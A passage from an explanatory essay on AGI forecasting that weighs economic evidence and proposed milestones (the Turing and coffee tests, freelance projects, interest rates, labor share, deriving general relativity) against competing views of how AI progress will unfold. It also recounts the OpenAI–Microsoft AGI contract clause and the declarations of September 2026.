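Christiano's view also fits the fact that systems with obvious gaps have found paying customers on an enormous scale, long before any AI could do everything a person can. The evidence on ability also supports gradual progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 tasks from American occupations. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. They tested only written tasks that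 a language model could attempt, so the result may not hold for design or physical work. But the larger part of Christiano's forecast was that weaker systems would transform the economy, and they have not done so yet.

Industries have changed in the order *AI 2027* predicted, with programming far ahead of everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor can explain this equally well, because programmers adopt new tools quickly and can test the results. Weak growth in output fits almost every view, including Yudkowsky's.

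The facts count most against the strong form of the threshold view, but they are consistent with Byrnes's version, which allows for a large industry built on language models.

The models of late 2026 are a harder test of the slow-adoption view, because nearly all the surveys and employment studies describe what firms did with much weaker systems. When Yotzov and colleagues surveyed the executives, the best AI could complete about 4% of freelance projects. If Christiano's figure is right, it can now complete about 40%.

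## Which early milestones would show real progress

Most of the economic data so far fit several views, so settling the dispute will depend on future events that are more likely under some views than others. People have proposed milestones for AI since 1950. AI has passed several, usually without the consequences people expected, and understanding why can help us choose better ones.

### What makes a milestone useful

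Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023) lists four requirements for a milestone: it should be easy to judge, have real effects on the economy or society, measure what people care about rather than a convenient substitute, and be impossible to meet in a way that misses the point. "An AI publishes a book" would have been a poor milestone, because Racter, a simple program, met it in 1984 with a book that drew attention only because a computer had written it.

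Only two of the article's candidates seemed to meet every requirement: excelling at the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. AI has since gone far beyond the Putnam, but national output and employment have hardly changed. Yudkowsky and Narayanan could both watch AI win a mathematics contest without changing their minds about the economy. A useful milestone must therefore also be one for which the competing views imply different outcomes.

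A test that AI can pass with a narrow trick is more informative when AI fails it than when AI passes. Suppose one view gives AI an 80 percent chance of having some ability by a certain date, and another gives it 20 percent. If only AI with the ability could pass the test, a pass would lead someone who found the views equally plausible to favor the first by four to one. But suppose AI without the ability still has an even chance of passing with a trick. The chance of a pass is then 90 percent on the first view and 60 percent on the second, so a pass favors the first by only three to two. A failure still favors the second by four to one.

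### Chess and the Turing test

Chess was a convenient milestone because it seemed to require reasoning and anyone could see who had won. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that Deep Blue could not readily apply its skill to anything else. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had a similar problem. People would have had to reprogram much of it and score new data by hand before it could work in insurance or a call center.

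A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. A trick can still fool some judges, though the test looked harder to game because they can ask about anything. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave them a reason to excuse its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. In a conversation printed in Scientific American (2017), it guessed that an ant has three legs.

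Language models later passed the Turing test much more convincingly. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges spent five minutes talking with both a person and a model. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character, but only 36 percent when it was not. The model was equally capable in both cases, so the difference came from the instruction to play a character. The neuroscientist Anil Seth calls the test one of "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

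Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of DeepMind, thought AI had arguably passed the Turing test already and proposed an economic test to replace it. An AI would get $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million by selling things online. The new test comes closer to what people want to know about AI, but one success could be luck, so the AI would have to succeed several times.

### Jobs as a test

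Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test in 2005. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he suggests measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample jobs include receptionist, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. He wanted a single system that could learn any of them, as a person can, rather than a special machine for each.

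Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test that weights jobs by pay. As *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes it, an AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. "Transformative AI" has arrived once AI can pass for jobs that account for half of all pay. The weighting makes a large difference. If six jobs pay $30,000 each and four pay $150,000 each, a machine that can do only the first six covers 60 percent of the jobs but 23 percent of the pay.

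Tests based on currently posted jobs can understate AI progress, a flaw Second Thoughts calls self-pollution. Once AI can do some kind of freelance work cheaply, clients stop posting it, so the share of posted jobs that AI can do may stay near zero however good AI gets. A fixed list of jobs avoids this problem. For example, about 40 percent of American workers were on farms around 1900, and machines have since taken over most of what they did. A list of today's jobs would miss that change, which a list from 1900 would show. The Remote Labor Index also uses a fixed set of projects, which is one reason to take the recent rise in its scores seriously.

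Nobody has run Nilsson's test in full, but running it every year with the same list of jobs would separate the views well. The fraction of jobs machines could do would stay low and then jump to nearly 100 percent if Ruthenis is right, or climb over a few years if Christiano is. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a quick climb in what machines can do, but would expect employers to take decades to act on it. The test therefore needs to measure both the fraction of jobs machines could do and the fraction they actually do.

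### Robot students and coffee

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) cites Goertzel's 2012 suggestion that AGI will exist when a robot can enroll in a university, take classes in the same way as people and earn a degree. Language models can now pass many university exams, but a student also has to remember last month's lecture, work with a group and find the laboratory. Exams are a reasonably good measure of what a student has learned because people who pass them can usually do those other things too, but a language model that passes may not be able to.

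Adams, Goertzel and colleagues proposed intermediate stages based on how children develop. They described seven scenarios: learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool, working through the school reading curriculum, understanding stories and scenes, attending high school, making coffee in a stranger's house, and doing the jobs in Nilsson's employment test. They deliberately left the scenarios unordered because researchers who start with robots and perception would reach them in a different order from those who start with language and logic.

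AI has gained abilities in a different order from children. It could write competent school essays years before it could master an unfamiliar game in about as few moves as a person, and robots still have trouble with a preschool's blocks and balls.

Adams and colleagues also offered a rough way to judge partial success, based on 14 areas of competence such as memory, planning and social interaction. Doing well in a quarter of them across several scenarios would be interesting progress, half would be very substantial progress, and 90 percent would mean that AGI was almost there. A high score can hide a crippling gap, such as a lack of memory. If tricky cognitive synergy is real, the rule would also understate progress, because a nearly complete system would score badly.

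Any long list of tasks also encourages developers to build what Adams and colleagues call a "big switch statement", a simple program that picks the right narrow system for each task. The researchers recommended broad families of tasks in settings the developers have not seen, such as an arbitrary preschool.

The coffee test is hard to pass with stored answers, because a developer could store a description of every coffee machine ever made but not the right movements for every kitchen. The robot has to knock on the door, explain itself to someone with no special knowledge of robots, find the kitchen, and make coffee to that person's taste with whatever equipment is there. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying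 kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though it made mistakes.

### Disagreement about the order

A milestone gives early warning only if it comes well before the thing it warns of, and experts have disagreed about the order in which AI milestones will arrive. In 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on AGI when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and become superhuman. Their paper *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) reports a consensus that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as other milestones, but the participants disagreed about the order of the other three.

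Some of the participants' reasons have held up well. One thought a machine might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader, which is roughly what happened. Others thought the Turing test would be harder than Nobel-quality science, because the machine would also have to hide its strengths and fake human weaknesses. They were wrong about the order, since GPT-4.5 passed the test well before AI proved famous conjectures, but it needed instructions to act like a particular person.

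Twenty-one people at one conference can't represent the whole field, but nearly all of them had worked on AI, and they could not agree which of three very different achievements would come first. Their disagreement is a reason not to treat any single achievement as proof that AGI is near.

### When AGI was a term in a contract

For several years, the arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely for anyone to say exactly when a system would qualify. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could make that decision, which gave it a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI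 would declare AGI too soon.

In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This test is more precise than the charter's definition, but it has little to do with generality. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. The companies could also have disagreed about whether a system was able to generate the profits before it had done so, since the test reportedly required only the ability.

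Under new terms agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI came earlier.

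OpenAI therefore had a reason to want an early verdict, while Microsoft had a reason to want a late one. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, delaying the verdict by a year would be worth $6 billion to Microsoft. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold changes incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay, vagueness and shifting definitions.

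The panel never had to rule on a declaration of AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. With billions of dollars at stake, they chose fixed dates instead. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

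### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, four months after AGI lost its contractual effect. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that in his view AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he left open whether the new era began with "this model, the last one, or the next one". Mondaq reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than a single threshold.

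Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reproduces the post, which also mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra and another 400,000 chips about to come online. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such declaration of the year; in the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

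The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus uses a list of ten tasks he devised with Miles Brundage, such as writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. He thinks Astra can do one or two of them. The list is specific, but hardly any human could do all ten tasks. Doing them all would be closer to superintelligence than to Legg's minimal AGI, so a system could fail the test and still be a minimal AGI.

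Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that Astra could have failed, so their declarations are weak evidence for any view. Five months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to a panel, and money would have depended on the panel's answer. By September, a declaration had no such consequences. The same week, according to Huxiu, Elon Musk said that AI should be able to do all digital work on its own by the end of 2027. His claim is more useful because people will be able to check it.

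Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who both helped popularize the idea of AGI, had more specific doubts. Goertzel told Musser that he could do everything Astra did, only more slowly. Bach thought a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. His doubt suggests another milestone, the amount of text a model needs to reach an adult's level. A 13-year-old has heard very roughly 100 million words, while developers train leading models on tens of trillions. If a new method suddenly closed most of that gap, it would be strong evidence for Byrnes's view that AGI will come from a learning method closer to the brain's.

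### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. He asked what should happen to the economy before that point, and looked for those signs in economic statistics.

His first group of tests concerns what people buy. Suppose the output of information goods grows by 20 percent a year and everything else grows by 1 percent. Total output then grows by about 2 percent a year if information goods are 5 percent of the economy, and by 10.5 percent if they are half. They would have to be about 95 percent of the economy for total output to grow by 19 percent a year, as Christiano's criterion requires. Rapid progress in computing therefore speeds up the whole economy only if people spend a growing share of their money on information goods. If the price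 of an information product halves and people buy 50 percent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50 percent more.

The second group concerns production. If computers and software can easily replace workers, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, the stock of capital should grow relative to output, and information technology should make up more of that stock over time. Productivity growth should also accelerate. Nordhaus expected wages to grow quickly too, because even a tiny share of an enormous output can be a lot of money. But in Restrepo's model, wages can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace a worker, so slow wage growth is not clear evidence against a singularity.

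Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and extrapolating the positive ones put the singularity around 2100 or later. His data came from before the current AI boom. Building data centers will now raise information technology's share of capital, so that test has become easier to pass whether or not AI turns out to be useful. Extrapolation also assumes gradual change, but on Yudkowsky's view, all of these tests could be negative a month before superintelligence arrived.

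### Interest rates and labor's share of income

Long-term interest rates might give earlier warning, because they depend on what investors expect. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years, or dead by then, have less reason to save, so they will lend only at a higher rate. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI soon.

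A simple calculation shows how strong the signal should be. Suppose investors think there is a probability $p$ that AI will make them either so rich or so dead that repayment in $T$ years will be worth almost nothing to them. To make up for this, the yearly interest rate has to rise by about

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}.$$

On a 30-year bond, a 10 percent chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, a 50 percent chance adds 2.3, and a 90 percent chance adds 7.7.

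Interest rates also move this much for other reasons. The inflation-adjusted rate on 30-year US government bonds rose from slightly below zero in late 2021 to about 2.5 percent in 2025. If expectations about AI were the only cause, the rise would mean that investors' perceived chance of a transformation had grown by about 60 percentage points, but higher central-bank rates and government borrowing explain much of it. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider a transformation nearly certain, though they may still give it some chance. Rates also reflect only what investors believe, and Yudkowsky expects most of them to be wrong until the transformation happens.

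Labor's share of income measures something that has already happened. In the third quarter of 2025, American workers received 53.8 percent of the income from business output, the lowest share since records began in 1947. But the share had fallen roughly ten percentage points since about 2000, and the decline began long before AI could do much office work. A fall of two or three percentage points a year for several years would be much harder to attribute to older causes.

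Output is the last indicator to show a change, because statisticians publish annual figures months after the year ends. If output doubled within a year, most people would notice long before the official estimate came out.

### Newer proposals

One milestone to watch is how well AI agents work together. The economic model of Imas and colleagues predicts giant AI firms only once doubling the number of agents more than doubles output. Ord estimates that doubling the number of agents multiplies output by about 1.4 to 1.6. A fair test would use jobs in which each step depends on the last, because almost any group does well at work that is easy to divide. It would also compare the group with a single agent given the same budget.

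Imas's prediction that wages will move before employment is easier to check, since governments and payroll companies already collect the data. But someone would have to name the occupations beforehand for it to be a real test, because with hundreds to choose from, you can always find some where wages fell first. Confirming the prediction would also do little to settle whether general intelligence has a threshold, because wages could fall first whether or not it does.

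Hassabis has proposed testing scientific creativity by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. A narrow program could not look up the answer, provided the developers had removed everything written later. The system would have some useful clues, because astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicted, and mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry Einstein would need.

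Examiners could also give partial credit. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct figure of 1.75. A system that reached only the smaller number would have matched the physics of the time. One that reached the larger number and explained Mercury's orbit would have found the main consequences of general relativity.

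A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers normally use, so the model might fail because it was poorly trained. A single success might also depend on hints from examiners who know the answer. Researchers could reduce both problems by testing models on dozens of discoveries with different cutoff dates. If Ruthenis is right, models would fail nearly all of these tests until AGI arrived and then pass nearly all of them. On the gradual view, each new model would get somewhat further or need fewer hints.

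### What each view predicts

In the table below, the prediction about output is Christiano's, the one about wages is Imas's, and the one about a brain-like learning method is Byrnes's. Most of the other entries are inferences from each view's reasoning, and people who hold the same view might disagree about them. "Research first" means the view that progress is gradual until AI automates AI research.

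A tenfold speed-up of AI research currently looks like the most informative milestone. On the research-first view, it could come within a year or two, while most of the economy still looked normal. On Christiano's original forecast, AI would by then have visibly sped up other work too. The freelance projects are the best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AI could do 90 percent of them and firms still paid people about as much for the same kinds of work five years later, slow adoption would be the best explanation.

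| Milestone | Threshold | Weaker AI transforms the economy | Slow adoption | Research first | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot makes coffee in most strangers' homes | Not until AGI, unless developers find a narrow solution | Sold while still unreliable | After long development for each chore | Soon after AI automates research | Robots tidy unfamiliar rooms, with mistakes (2025) |
| AI completes 90% of a fixed set of freelance projects | Not before AGI | Before AGI, with large effects on pay | Possible, but clients adapt slowly | Around the time AI automates research | About 40% |
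| A model reaches adult level from as many words as a person hears | Suddenly, through a new method | Data needs fall step by step | Little effect by itself | After AI starts to invent learning methods | Developers use tens of trillions of words |
| AI derives general relativity from 1911 knowledge | Complete failure, then success | Partial success first | Little effect outside science | Once AI has good research judgment | No announced success |
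| Doubling the number of agents at least doubles output | Only with AGI | Gradual improvement | Possible, but people still supervise | First inside AI companies | 1.4 to 1.6 times by Ord's estimates |
| AI makes one company's AI research ten times as fast | Only with AGI | After large gains in other work | Unlikely soon | While most of the economy looks normal | About twice as fast at Anthropic, not all due to AI |
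| Wages fall before employment in exposed occupations | Little change in either before AGI | Yes, in one occupation after another | Small changes in both | Programmers first | Fits freelancers but not young employees |
| Labor's share of American business income falls below 45% | Not before AGI | Before AGI | Only over decades | After AI automates research | About 54% in 2025 |
| Thirty-year interest rates exceed 6% after inflation because of AI | Only if investors see AGI coming | Years before AGI | No | Shortly before the acceleration, if at all | About 2.5% in 2025 |
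| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | No | Yes | Neither happens for decades | Probably not | Growth of about 3% a year |
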